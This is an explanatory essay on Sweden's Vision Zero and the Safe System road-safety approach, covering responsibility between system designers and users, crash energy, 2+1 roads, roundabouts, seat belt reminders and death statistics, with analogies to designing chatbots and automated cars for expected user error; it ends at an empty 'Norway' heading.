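# Designing AI deployment safety around expected user error: what road safety's move away from user blame can and cannot teach

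## What does it mean to design for user error instead of blaming users?

Designing for user error means assuming that users will make mistakes, and building and running a system so that an ordinary mistake does not kill or maim anyone. Railways, airlines and factories worked this way before road authorities did. Sweden brought the approach to road traffic in 1997 with Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody dies or is seriously injured on the roads. Other countries have since copied it, often under the name Safe System. Companies, regulators and courts now argue over how to divide responsibility between the providers and users of automated cars and chatbots.

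In 1995 five young people died on the E4 motorway at Stockholm when their car hit the concrete base of a lamp post. Claes Tingvall, who did most to start Sweden's Vision Zero policy, writes in his memoir of it, *Vision Zero* (2023), that the car had probably aquaplaned. One could blame the driver for losing control on a wet road, since Swedish law required road users to take the care that conditions demanded. One could also start with the road's design. Somebody had placed a rigid block beside the busiest road in Sweden, where a car was going to hit it sooner or later.

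The same two descriptions fit an invented example about a chatbot. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child and types the child's weight as 40, meaning pounds. The chatbot treats the number as kilograms and returns a dose 2.2 times too large. The parent left out the unit and did not check the packet. But the company also released a product that calculates a dose from a bare number without asking for the unit, although people often mix up pounds and kilograms. Blaming the parent leads to a reminder to read the packet, while looking at the design leads to a chatbot that asks "pounds or kilograms?" before giving a dose.

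### How Sweden came to adopt Vision Zero

Since 1982, the Swedish parliament had set national goals for a continuous fall in road deaths and injuries, with a steeper fall in risk for pedestrians and cyclists than for motorists. Much of the work aimed to change behaviour. The programme for 1995–2000, for example, sought fewer drunk drivers, fewer speeders and more cyclists in helmets. In *The Vision Zero and its Consequences*, an extract from the ministry memorandum that prepared the new policy, Belin, Johansson and colleagues (1997) objected that the law put practically all responsibility on the individual road user and no matching duty on the people who designed the roads.

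They compared roads with railways and airlines. In the early 1990s, 5.8 car drivers died per billion kilometres travelled in Sweden, against 0.07 people on the state railways and none on commercial airlines. They argued that railways and airlines had built safety into the system, while roads relied on everyone behaving well. Design does not explain the whole gap, since trained professionals drive trains and fly airliners, as Belin and his co-authors themselves pointed out.

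Tingvall became director of traffic safety at the Swedish Road Administration at the start of 1995, after work that included child car seats for the insurer Folksam. On 26 January the infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, asked the administration's managers how many road deaths Sweden should have as its long-term target. Tingvall answered "Zero". Uusmann had a background in occupational safety, and Tingvall compared the roads to a workplace, where an employer may not sacrifice employees' lives for efficiency. She wanted to hear more. That evening the administration's director general told him that a director of traffic safety who talked about zero should not expect to stay long.

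He stayed, and presented the ideas at the national road-safety conference without asking the regional directors, who were furious. Tingvall warns that his account is not objective, and he denies that any plan or worked-out ideology lay behind the first steps. Parliament's adoption of Vision Zero on 9 October 1997 is better documented. *Vision Zero. How a Policy Innovation is Dashed by Interest Conflicts* (2012), by Belin and Tillgren, records it and examines what happened to the policy afterwards.

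The goal concerns death and lasting injury, and allows for crashes that only dent cars or bruise people. It also had no end date. Belin and colleagues wrote that it was neither possible nor particularly meaningful to say when Sweden would reach it, or at what cost. Parliament set dates only for interim targets. In *Trafiksäkerhet m.m*, a report from the 1999–2000 session, the parliamentary transport committee (Trafikutskottet) cited one of these targets, which was to have at least 50 percent fewer road deaths by 2007 than in 1996. Some accounts wrongly give 2020 as Sweden's deadline for zero, possibly borrowing the year from Volvo Cars, which in 2008 set 2020 as its own date for ending deaths and serious injuries in new Volvos.

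### Who must do what

The memorandum divided responsibility in three statements, which in shortened form run:

1. The designers of the road transport system always bear the ultimate responsibility for its design, operation and use, and so for the level of safety in the whole system.
2. Road users must follow the rules that the designers set.
3. If road users break the rules because they lack knowledge, acceptance or ability, or if injuries occur anyway, the designers must take further steps to prevent death and serious injury.

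The word "acceptance" extends the designers' duty to people who break rules on purpose, such as a driver who knows the speed limit but thinks it is silly. Tingvall recalls that the sentence about users failing was so controversial that it was in the draft on some days and gone on others, though it stayed in the final version. As Belin and Tillgren describe the result, responsibility starts with the designers and returns to them whenever users fail to do their part.

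The government defined system designers to include the public and private bodies responsible for roads, vehicles and transport services, as well as traffic rules, education, policing, rescue and medical care. Belin and Tillgren remark that this covers nearly everyone except individual road users. Such a broad definition doesn't specify which designer has to act after a particular death.

The statements also did not fully become law. In 2000, an official inquiry reported that Swedish legislation left designers' duty to prevent injuries essentially unregulated, and it proposed a statute. The government never carried the proposal through, and Belin and Tillgren conclude that by 2009 Sweden had put the duty into law only minimally. *Zero Road Deaths and Serious Injuries* (2016), a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, describes designers' responsibility as more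 of an ethical statement, in contrast to users' duties, which many countries write into law. Advocates of Vision Zero who call designers "ultimately responsible" are therefore describing a commitment by governments that an injured person could seldom enforce in court.

### Why "94 percent human error" is a poor guide to prevention

People who want road-safety work to concentrate on drivers often cite the statistic that human error causes 94 or 95 percent of crashes. The American version comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a short summary by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to the vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather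 in 2 percent. They could not determine the reason in the rest.

The method tends to produce a high figure for drivers. The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events, and the driver is usually the last person able to do anything. The investigators also examined vehicles only from the outside, so they could notice a bald tyre more easily than a hidden defect. The 94 percent includes illegal manoeuvres and driving too fast for the conditions as well as innocent slips.

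NHTSA warned that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault. Stanford CIS (2013), a note from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society on an older figure of 93 percent, reports that several NHTSA officials deliberately avoided talking about causation. But one Maine resident cited the 94 percent figure to state legislators as an argument against vehicle inspections, although the survey provides little support for that argument because it did not include detailed inspections. In January 2022 the agency's own website, in a passage promoting automated vehicles, still stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", as Sentinel Colorado reported. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, called this dangerous. She explained in Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) that her investigators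 look at the vehicle, the road and the regulator as well as the road user.

Even a perfect count of crash causes would not show what to do about them. A fatal crash needs several conditions at once, and removing any one of them may prevent the death. On the E4, these included water on the road, a driver who lost control, and the concrete. Even if an investigator correctly recorded the driver as the critical reason, a roadside without the concrete might have saved all five people. For the same reason, the shares of different causes need not add up to 100 percent. If every fatal crash in a country involved both a driver's error and a rigid roadside object, each would be a factor in 100 percent of the deaths.

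The useful cause to identify is therefore the one that somebody can change reliably and at an acceptable cost. Tingvall used to illustrate this with traffic lights, where the main danger is a driver running a red light by mistake. He asked audiences who had the better chance of reducing the risk of death there, the drivers or the authority that could build a roundabout.

This reasoning does not prove that changing roads and vehicles always works better than changing behaviour. According to the International Transport Forum, speed limits, compulsory seat belts and helmets, and new roads all contributed to large early falls in road deaths in rich countries. The 94 percent figure is irrelevant to the choice between these approaches. Only trials of particular measures can show whether a campaign, a fine or a barrier saves more lives.

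### Blame and the duty to repair

Responsibility can be backward-looking, meaning blame for a wrong already done, or forward-looking, meaning the task of preventing the next death. Fahlquist (2006), in *Responsibility ascriptions and Vision Zero*, argues that this distinction makes the Swedish division of responsibility easier to understand. A court can convict a drunk driver while the road authority still has the job of clearing the roadside, and giving the authority that job does not make the driver less guilty.

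In practice people confuse the two, as they did after the E4 crash. The road administration's regional director wanted to put back the damaged lamp post with its concrete base. He argued that leaving it out would imply that the administration blamed itself, which would be traumatic for the staff. Tingvall held that nobody could blame the administration for the five deaths, but that it should still stop using such bases. The administration dropped the plan, but it had come close to restoring the hazard for fear of blame.

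Vision Zero's founders contributed to this confusion. One of the ethical rules that Tingvall and his colleagues wrote in 1996 assigns responsibility for every death to whoever is in charge of the system's design. Tingvall now says the rule means that crash investigations should look for design defects instead of a guilty party. Without that explanation, the rule still sounds like an accusation, and he concedes that staff may feel responsible for deaths even when nobody intends them to.

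### Slips, misjudgements and violations

Designers who expect errors need to know what kinds to expect. The National Academies' *Applying the Safe System Approach to Transportation Planning, Design, and Operations* (2025), a US guide for road agencies, uses a classification associated with the psychologist James Reason: slips are errors in carrying out an intention, lapses are failures of memory, and mistakes are errors in the plan itself. Because "mistake" covers all three in everyday English, "misjudgement" is a clearer word for a faulty plan. Violations differ from these errors because the user breaks a rule deliberately, though usually without wanting to hurt anyone.

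| Kind | What happens | On the road | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The intention is right, the action is not | Pressing the accelerator instead of the brake | Pasting in the wrong document |
| Lapse | The user forgets something | Driving at dusk without headlights | Leaving out a medicine already taken |
| Misjudgement | The plan is wrong | Overtaking into too small a gap | Trusting a fluent answer that nobody has checked |
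| Violation | The user knowingly breaks a rule | Speeding | Giving a false age to pass an age limit |

Product designers also use the term "foreseeable misuse" for use that the maker did not intend but could reasonably have predicted from how people behave. It can include any row of the table. A company may state in its terms that its chatbot gives no medical advice and still know that parents will ask it about doses.

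People disagree about how far the duty to protect extends to the last row. The National Academies want roads that never expose anyone, including people who travel recklessly, to forces the body cannot bear. Norway, which has based its road-safety work on its own Vision Zero since 2001, defined the duty more narrowly. In *Nullvisjonen og Safe System*, Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues (2025) compare Norway with Sweden and quote a Norwegian action plan for 2006–2009 under which the authorities must protect people from the fatal consequences of unintended errors, while road users must avoid deliberate violations. On their cautious reading, road designers in Norway may not be responsible for protecting people who speed, although designers in Sweden are. They suggest one practical reason is that Norway has many lightly used county roads, and rebuilding all of them to protect people who speed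 may be unrealistic.

### The goal and the method

"Safe System" began as a less provocative name for Vision Zero. Tingvall moved to Australia in 1998 and explained Vision Zero to the head of the state of Victoria's road authority, who hated it. Eric Howard, the authority's director of traffic safety, or someone on his staff then came up with the new name. Tingvall still treats the two names as synonyms, but international usage now separates them. As Nævestad and colleagues explain, Vision Zero is the goal, and the Safe System approach is the method for reaching it.

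The International Transport Forum bases the method on four principles. People make mistakes that lead to crashes. The human body can withstand only limited force. Those who design, build, manage and use roads and vehicles share responsibility with those who care for the injured. Every part of the system needs strengthening so that if one part fails, the others still protect people. Speed limits, barriers and car design put these principles into practice.

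"Shared" responsibility is weaker than the "ultimate" responsibility in the Swedish memorandum, and governments can use the term to ask less of themselves. The 106 studies that Nævestad and colleagues reviewed differ somewhat on how much responsibility falls on the individual and how much on the system. Countries also adapt Vision Zero so freely to local conditions that, the reviewers write, there may be as many versions as places that have adopted it. Readers therefore learn little from a government's announcement that it has adopted Vision Zero unless they also know what its designers have committed to do.

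### Automated cars and chatbots

In a partly automated car, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a human must supervise at all times. The standards body SAE classes this as Level 2. It creates an opportunity for a new error, overreliance, which means accepting a system's output or control when it is wrong or beyond its limits. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, a March 2026 speech on two crashes that killed three people, Homendy said that decades of research had found humans poorly suited to monitoring automation. She leaves lane-centring switched off in her own Level 2 car because she knows she would get distracted.

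A driverless car does all the driving within set conditions, and nobody inside supervises it. This changes who the user is. The company that runs the car now has to follow the traffic rules as well as design the vehicle, and it must expect errors from passengers and everyone around the car, including pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce more text. The user decides what to ask, what to leave out, and whether to act on the answer. Design is often split between two companies, one that trains the model and one that builds it into a product. In the paracetamol example, either company could have made the chatbot ask for the unit.

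## How do roads and cars make human mistakes survivable?

Designers can keep crash forces within what the human body can bear by slowing traffic, separating cars from things they might hit, or making those things give way on impact. Lie, Tingvall and colleagues (2022) write in *Automated Vehicles* that before Vision Zero, the Swedish Road Administration mainly aimed to reduce accidents of any kind. Vision Zero instead aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries, so a junction where a bumper gets dented every week could matter less than a quiet rural road where two people die each year.

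### Crash energy

A moving car has kinetic energy E = ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. In a crash, that energy goes into crumpling metal, bending barriers and breaking bones. Because the energy depends on the square of the speed, a driver who slows from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the speed by 40 percent but the energy by 64 percent. For a 1,500 kg car, the energy falls from about 145 kilojoules to 52.

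Slower drivers also have a better chance of stopping in time. In training slides from 2022, the Swedish Transport Administration assumes that an alert driver reacts in one second and then brakes hard on dry asphalt. On those assumptions, a driver at 30 km/h stops in just under 13 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers almost 14 metres before the driver touches the brake. If a child steps out 13 metres ahead, the slower driver just manages to stop, while the faster one hits the child at 50 km/h.

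A crash is also usually less dangerous if the car stops over a longer distance. A car that goes from 50 km/h to zero within half a metre has an average deceleration of about 20 g, or twenty times gravity. Over five metres, the average is about 2 g. This is why the concrete base on the E4 was so dangerous, and why a barrier that bends is safer than a wall. In *Rural Road Design According to the Safe System Approach*, Stigson, Kullgren and Andersson (2022) plot recordings from instruments in cars that crashed. When the average acceleration stayed below a critical level, a crash could last longer without a higher risk of injury. The car body, belt and airbag all help keep the occupants' acceleration low. Pedestrians have no comparable protection, so the impact speed has to be low for them.

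### What speed can a person survive?

In a 1999 paper, Tingvall and Narelle Haworth proposed a maximum speed for each kind of crash that can happen on a road. They assumed that every car was as safe as the best designs and that everyone in it wore a seat belt.

| Type of road or junction | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians can collide | 30 km/h |
| Cars can hit each other from the side, as at a crossroads | 50 km/h |
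| Cars can collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| Cars can hit only the road's own fittings, such as barriers | 100 km/h or more |

The side-impact speed is lower than the head-on speed because a car door leaves little space to absorb a blow, while a bonnet can crumple. According to the European Commission's *Designing to keep injury severity low*, Sweden made these speeds design guidelines, and the Dutch road-safety programme, Sustainable Safety, also adopted them.

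The figures look more exact than they are. Tingvall and six other specialists later wrote in *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle* (Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, 2023) that in 1999 there were no data to validate them. Most studies define "safe" as a 10 percent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025). By that standard, 70 km/h is too fast for a head-on crash. In American crash data that Rizzi and colleagues cite, the risk of serious injury was 1 percent when each car was travelling at 28 km/h at impact, 10 percent at 53 km/h and 50 percent at 76 km/h.

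Age also makes a large difference. In a crash that changes a car's speed by 48 km/h, men over 55 are two and a half times as likely to be seriously injured as younger men. A single limit therefore protects an average adult better than a frail one. Rizzi and colleagues concluded that no impact with a car is reliably harmless to pedestrians, since even a gentle one can throw a person to the ground.

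In 2008 Sweden began adapting rural speed limits to each road's safety standard, and the changes provided some evidence on the effects of those limits. In *Results*, a presentation of Swedish evaluations, Vadeby reports that lowering limits from 90 to 80 km/h saved about 14 lives a year. But on the best motorways, where the limit rose from 110 to 120 km/h, about 15 more people a year were seriously injured. The "or more" in the table's last row should therefore not be taken to mean that any speed is acceptable.

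### The safety chain

A car's speed at impact also depends on what happens in the seconds before. Tingvall's "safety chain" divides those seconds, and what follows, into stages where a designer can add a safeguard. For example, a driver on a rural road without a barrier might look down at a phone and drift towards an oncoming car.

The chain starts with normal driving, when the speed limit, the seat belt and the driver's sobriety already determine how well the later safeguards can work. When the car begins to drift, a lane-departure warning or a rumble strip alerts the driver, who can still steer back. At the same stage, electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Lie and colleagues estimate that drivers get into critical situations several times a year and nearly always get out of them.

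If the driver does not react, the car brakes automatically and tightens the belts, and it can release both if the danger passes. Once a crash is unavoidable, continued braking lowers the impact speed. During the crash, the belts, airbags and the car's crumpling structure spread the force over more time and more of the occupant's body. Afterwards, survival can depend on how soon an ambulance arrives, and recovery can depend on rehabilitation.

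It is best to stop a crash early in the chain of events, but *The Safe System Approach* (Larsson and Tingvall, 2013) advises designers to start from the injury and work backwards, because some events will get past every earlier safeguard. A safeguard that fails to prevent a crash may still make it easier to survive. For example, stability control may not keep a car out of the oncoming lane, but it makes the car less likely to enter sideways, with only a door to protect the occupants.

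### From a survivable crash to a speed limit

Working backwards also produces a speed limit. Volvo Cars and the Swedish road authority did the calculation together, and Eugensson, Ivarsson and colleagues (2011), in *Cars Are Driven on Roads*, published it. They started with the impact speed that people could survive without serious injury and added the speed that automatic braking could remove beforehand:

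- In a head-on crash between cars, 60 km/h is survivable and braking removes 20, so drivers may travel at 80 km/h.
- When a car hits a pedestrian, 30 km/h is survivable and braking removes 10, so drivers may travel at 40 km/h.

In both cases the braking removes about 44 percent of the car's kinetic energy. Without automatic braking, the same reasoning gives maximum speeds of only 60 and 30 km/h. This is a problem for a road authority because the same speed limit applies to new and old cars.

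The calculation also divides the work between two system designers, the carmaker and the road authority. The carmaker has to make head-on crashes survivable at speeds up to 80 km/h, and the road authority has to make them impossible at higher speeds, usually with a barrier. Swedish policy now roughly follows this division. According to Eveby and Håkansson's (2024) review of what Sweden means by Vision Zero, only roads with a median barrier get limits above 80 km/h, except for some roads with little traffic.

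Both figures in the head-on calculation were forecasts about cars of 2020 and later. In 2023, Rizzi and colleagues still expected a 60 km/h impact to be safe only in cars of 2030. They also doubted that automatic braking would cut speed by 20 km/h when two cars meet corner to corner, because the system has little time to detect the danger. Ice would reduce the effect further. If the other vehicle is a lorry, its weight throws the car backwards, so they recommend 50 km/h for both vehicles.

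This calculation holds only if drivers keep to the speed limit. A driver who does 100 km/h on an 80 km/h road, and whose brakes take off the same 20 km/h, hits the other car at 80 km/h instead of 60. In crash tests that Rizzi and colleagues cite, the risk of serious injury was 15 percent at 64 km/h and 59 percent at 80 km/h.

A further objection to drawing a sharp boundary between the car's job and the road's is that the Safe System approach relies on duplication. Aarts (2023), in *Road Safety Thematic Report*, compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and a person comes to harm only where the holes line up. Eugensson and colleagues hoped that a sharp boundary would remove unnecessary duplication and allow lighter, cheaper cars, but they conceded that road authorities might build their barriers late and that overlapping protection could then reduce casualties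 sooner. As long as many fast roads have no barrier, the case for overlap seems stronger.

For cars of 2030, Rizzi and colleagues proposed intervening earlier in the chain of events that leads to a crash. They assumed a car that never goes too fast to stop within the area its sensors cover, even if the driver wants to go faster. They still recommended only 5 to 7 km/h where pedestrians might step out from behind parked cars, and 40 km/h where the sensors have a clear view. Some streets would therefore have a lower speed despite the better technology, because the group no longer accepted a car hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h. The proposal rests mostly on agreement among seven experts and partly on crash data.

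### 2+1 roads

In the 1990s almost 100 people a year died on about 3,700 km of Swedish main roads, most of them two-lane roads 13 metres wide. *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barriers* (2009), from the Swedish road research institute VTI, puts this at nearly a quarter of deaths on the national road network. Most victims died in head-on crashes or after running off the road. Overtaking accounts for only 10 to 15 percent of head-on crashes in Sweden, according to the Swedish Transport Administration (2019). In the rest, a driver crossed the middle for some other reason, such as a skid or a moment's inattention.

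Rebuilding all these roads as motorways would have cost too much, so engineers fitted three lanes into the existing width, two in one direction and one in the other. The extra lane on these 2+1 roads switches sides every few kilometres so that drivers in both directions can overtake. A steel-cable barrier separates the two directions, so a driver who drifts across the road hits the cable instead of an oncoming lorry. When the authorities put up the first barrier in the summer of 1998, it met "considerable scepticism", according to the Swedish Transport Administration's *Median Barriers*.

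Deaths on the converted roads fell by 77 percent, according to Vadeby. Deaths and serious injuries together fell by 63 percent where the limit was 90 km/h and by 51 percent where it was 110 km/h. The number of injury crashes barely changed, drivers hit the cables rather often, and they drove about 2 km/h faster on the roads with a 90 km/h limit. This comes close to demonstrating the theory directly, because people kept making mistakes but far fewer of them died.

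*Säker framkomlighet*, a later Swedish evaluation, compares narrower rebuilt roads, 9 metres wide, with similar roads that were not rebuilt. It also corrects for regression to the mean, the tendency of a road with an unusually bad record to improve on its own. Deaths and serious injuries fell by 62 percent, even though the authorities had raised the speed limit on almost all the stretches from 90 to 100 km/h. The follow-up period was short, so the exact figure may change.

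The same evaluation allows a rough comparison between warning drivers and stopping their cars. Rumble strips along the centre of ordinary two-lane roads reduced deaths and serious injuries by 15 percent. Between junctions, 2+1 roads with painted lines and a rumble strip in the middle reduced them by about 44 percent, and narrow 2+1 roads with a barrier by 71 percent. The roads differed, and the estimate for the painted ones is uncertain, but the order is what one would expect if some drivers fail to react to a warning.

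Aarts cites an estimate that 4,000 km of 2+1 roads save 100 lives a year in Sweden. That looks somewhat high, since 77 percent of nearly 100 deaths is fewer than 80, unless growing traffic would have raised the toll. But the design reduces a road's capacity by some 15 percent, and drivers can no longer turn left wherever they like. Pedestrians and cyclists also need another route, which Eveby and Håkansson admit planners sometimes neglect. Other countries have still judged the design worth copying. In April 2025 Lithuania announced that it would convert the highway from Vilnius to Utena into a 2+1 road (ETSC, *Lithuania to build 2+1 road following Road Safety Exchange partnership with Sweden*, 2025).

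### Roundabouts

At a crossroads with traffic lights, one driver who misses a red light can hit another car in the side at full speed. At a roundabout, everyone has to slow down to get round the island, and cars that collide usually meet at a shallow angle. Tingvall and Haworth concluded that a safe junction may have more accidents than a less safe one, as long as none of them causes lasting harm.

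There is strong evidence that roundabouts reduce deaths. *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (2017), a meta-analysis of 44 studies, estimates that they reduce fatal accidents by about 65 percent and accidents with injuries by about 40 percent. Its results for accidents that damage only property are ambiguous. An earlier review of research outside the United States, *Effects on Road Safety of Converting Intersections to Roundabouts*, reports that such accidents often increase where three roads meet. In Denmark, however, they decreased. Trafitec's *Sikkerhedseffekter af rundkørsler* (2023) examined 332 conversions there and, after allowing for general trends and regression to the mean, found that deaths fell by 87 percent, injuries by 60 percent and property-damage accidents by 16 percent.

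Cyclists may not share these gains. Stigson and colleagues cite studies in which roundabouts reduced injuries to pedestrians but increased collisions between cars and bicycles. At 91 roundabouts in Flanders, Daniels and colleagues (2008) estimated that crashes injuring cyclists had risen by 27 percent, with an uncertainty range from no change to a 61 percent rise, and that the most serious ones had risen by more than 40 percent. A driver looking for a gap between cars can overlook a cyclist, who has no car body for protection. Small design details also matter, in ways that are hard to predict from general principles. In Denmark, roundabouts with coloured cycle lanes had worse results than those with plain ones, and roundabouts with central islands more than two metres high had the best results.

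### Belt reminders, alcohol interlocks and speed assistance

All the speeds above are based on people wearing seat belts. In the mid-1990s most Swedes did, but only 40 percent of the car occupants who died had been wearing one. A group of researchers, officials, insurers and manufacturers found that most people who travelled unbelted were in favour of belts, so another campaign about the benefits would have achieved little. The group wrote a specification for an in-car seat belt reminder, and Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, later included it in its assessments.

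Krafft and colleagues (2006) studied 3,000 Swedish drivers and found that belt use was 82.3 percent in cars without a seat belt reminder, 93.0 percent in cars with a mild one and 98.9 percent in cars with a full one. The people at risk are those without a belt, and their share fell from 17.7 percent with no reminder to 1.1 percent with a full one, about a sixteenfold drop. The mild reminder cut it by a factor of only two and a half.

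A 2008 study by Lie and colleagues found a smaller difference. In cars with reminders, 97.5 percent of drivers wore belts, compared with 85.8 percent in cars without, so the share of unbelted drivers was about one-sixth as large. Both studies compared people in different cars, and those who choose a newer or safer model may be more careful anyway. Still, the Swedish group's diagnosis seems right, because a buzzer would hardly have persuaded so many unbelted drivers if most of them had been opposed to wearing belts.

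Eugensson and colleagues set a lower standard for designers than the 1997 memorandum did when drivers break the rules on purpose. They thought a target of zero deaths was neither logical nor realistic for serious violations. They wanted cars to give unbelted occupants some protection, but classed disconnecting a belt reminder as a violation.

A designer often does not need to know the driver's motive. Larsson and Tingvall point out that people also run red lights, forget their belts and sometimes speed without meaning to. An alcohol interlock tests the driver's breath and keeps the engine from starting if it detects too much alcohol. It works equally well on drivers who know they are drunk and on those who wrongly think last night's wine has worn off. Tingvall and Haworth recommended interlocks and speed limiters in 1999, but warned that a device fitted only to new cars takes years to have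 much effect.

Employers have adopted alcohol interlocks faster than private buyers. By 2017, 97 percent of the buses in Swedish public transport had one, according to the industry association Sveriges Bussföretag. Drivers suspected of drink-driving can also apply to drive with an interlock instead of losing their licence.

Speed assistance comes in three strengths. An open system beeps or makes the accelerator vibrate when the driver exceeds the limit. A half-open system makes the pedal harder to press, and a closed system prevents speeding. An open system helps a driver who missed a sign but does little to stop one who speeds deliberately because they are late for work. Only a closed system reliably prevents such violations, but it is also the easiest to criticize as paternalistic. EU law now requires some form of speed assistance in new cars.

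Speed cameras show that a small drop in average speed can prevent many deaths. Sweden marks its cameras with signs because the aim is to slow drivers down, not to fine them. Vadeby reports that average speeds at the cameras fell by only 4.3 percent, while deaths fell by 30 percent. The fastest drivers slowed down the most.

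## Have road deaths fallen, and did the approach cause it?

Road deaths in Sweden have fallen by about 85 percent since the mid-1960s, and by more than 60 percent since parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997. The policy's contribution to the later fall is much harder to establish. Deaths had already been falling for three decades, and for years they fell about as fast in Great Britain, which had no such policy.

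### Sweden from 1965 to 2025

Swedish road deaths peaked at 1,313 in both 1965 and 1966, according to the International Transport Forum. Deaths fell to 203 in 2025, the lowest number since the end of the Second World War. The official statistics, Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), give this as 1.9 deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, 71 percent lower than the rate in 2000.

| Year | Road deaths | What happened |
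|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1,313 | Second of two equal peak years |
| 1997 | 541 | Parliament adopted Vision Zero |
| 2000 | 591 | Deaths had risen since adoption |
| 2007 | 471 | Deadline for the first interim target, about 270 |
| 2010 | 266 | First year in which the count left out suicides |
| 2013 | 260 | Progress slowed from about this point |
| 2020 | 204 | Deadline for the second interim target, 220 |
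| 2025 | 203 | Lowest number since the war |

Sweden missed its first interim target by a wide margin. Instead of halving between 1996 and 2007, deaths fell by only about 12 percent.

The second target was at most 220 deaths in 2020 (European Commission, 2021), and Sweden met it with 204. The pandemic helped a little, and so did a change in how deaths are counted. Since 2010 the official count has systematically excluded suicides, which average 28 a year according to Trafikanalys' *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026), but officials had set the target against a baseline from before that change. With 28 suicides added, the 2020 total would be about 232, slightly above the target. If the older counts included suicides at the same rate, the fall in the death rate since 2000 also shrinks, from 71 to about 67 percent.

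The current target is to halve annual road deaths from the 2017–2019 average by 2030, to at most 133. Trafikanalys considers this unlikely. Deaths have fallen by an average of 3.4 percent a year since the baseline period and would now have to fall by at least 8.6 percent a year to meet the target.

Even the 3.4 percent figure somewhat overstates Sweden's progress, because the baseline includes 2018, an unusually bad year with 324 deaths. Deaths fell by only 8 percent between 2019, when 221 people died, and 2025. Over the same six years, deaths in the European Union fell by 15 percent, according to ETSC's *20th Annual Road Safety Performance Index (PIN Report)* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025* lists Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Poland and Romania as the countries on course to halve their deaths by 2030. Some of these still have far higher death rates than Sweden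 and more of the obvious improvements left to make. But Sweden's own progress has also slowed. Its deaths fell by more than half between 2000 and 2013, even after allowing for suicides, and by 22 percent over the next twelve years.

### Serious injuries and cyclists

Progress on lasting injuries has been worse. Sweden's two measures of serious injury moved in opposite directions in 2025. Police reported 1,529 severely injured people, down from 1,597 in 2024. But the estimated number of people with injuries likely to cause lasting impairment rose by about 5 percent, to around 5,000, according to the minutes of a meeting between Swedish authorities, insurers and road-safety organizations (Mörk (2026), in *GNS möte nr 2 2026*). The second measure is closer to what Vision Zero set out to prevent. It also captures more bicycle accidents, because hospitals treat many cyclists whom the police never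 hear about.

Cyclists account for just over half of these 5,000 people, and their number has grown markedly in recent years. The figure includes riders of electric scooters, which have become common in Swedish cities. About 80 percent of cyclists' accidents involve nobody else. Another 2,700 people were seriously injured in falls while walking, for example on ice, but the road-safety target does not cover them.

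Better reporting may explain some of the increase. A new law on the national accident database widened hospitals' duty to report, and the number of registered serious injuries rose after it took effect in 2022. But the law can't be the whole explanation, since *Factors related to the increasing number of seriously injured cyclists and pedestrians* examined a rise in one Swedish urban region between 2003 and 2017, before the law existed.

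Trends in deaths also differ between people inside and outside cars. About half of those who die on Swedish roads are in a passenger car, and their number has fallen sharply, while the number of cyclists killed has not changed in fifteen years. The Swedish Transport Administration, Trafikverket, credits better roads and safer cars for the fall among car occupants. This fits what is known about single measures, since median barriers and airbags don't protect someone who falls off a bicycle.

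Road deaths can also fall because people avoid dangerous roads. Children made up around 12 percent of Swedish road deaths in the late 1980s and have made up about 5 percent over the past decade. Trafikanalys attributes part of the more recent decline in child deaths to children travelling less on their own, since younger children now walk and cycle less and their parents drive them more. A street may therefore have few child deaths because parents consider it too dangerous for children.

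### Was the fall faster than it would have been anyway?

Swedish road deaths have halved since Vision Zero began in 1997, but they were already falling at a similar rate. They fell by an average of 2.8 percent a year from 1966 to 1997 and by 3.4 percent a year from 1997 to 2025, or 3.0 percent with suicides added back. This simple comparison gives little support to the claim by Smart City Sweden, which promotes Swedish urban solutions abroad, that Vision Zero "has led to a halving of deaths on Swedish roads".

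That may be unfair to Vision Zero. Compulsory seat belts and the first drink-driving controls had already saved many lives by 1997, and a country that has used up its easiest measures may need a better policy just to keep deaths falling at the same rate. A fairer test would compare Sweden with a similar country that did not adopt the approach.

Great Britain is a reasonable comparison for Sweden, because it had no national Vision Zero or Safe System policy in 1997 and its roads were already about as safe as Sweden's. British deaths fell 49 percent, from 3,599 in 1997 to 1,850 in 2010. Swedish deaths fell about as much over the same period, by 51 percent, or 46 percent with suicides added back. From 2010 to 2019, British deaths fell by only 5 percent, while Swedish deaths fell by a further 17 percent.

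This could be a delayed effect of Vision Zero, since rebuilding roads takes time. But Britain also used measures that Vision Zero recommends. It had thousands of roundabouts and speed cameras, and its drivers bought many of the same car models as Swedes did. The comparison therefore tests the value of the national policy and its name more than that of forgiving design. Scotland has since set its own targets for 2030. Transport Scotland's *Progress towards casualty reduction targets for 2030* reports 134 deaths in 2025, which is 23 percent below the 2014–2018 average but not on track to meet the target.

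The decline extends well beyond these two countries. Elvik (2016), in *Why is it so difficult to explain the decline in traffic fatalities?*, notes that deaths in many highly motorized countries have dropped by about 80 percent from a peak around 1970. By the time he wrote, Sweden's deaths had also fallen about 80 percent from their own peak. Whatever happened on Swedish roads after 1997, most of the long decline needs an explanation that also applies to countries without Vision Zero.

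### Norway

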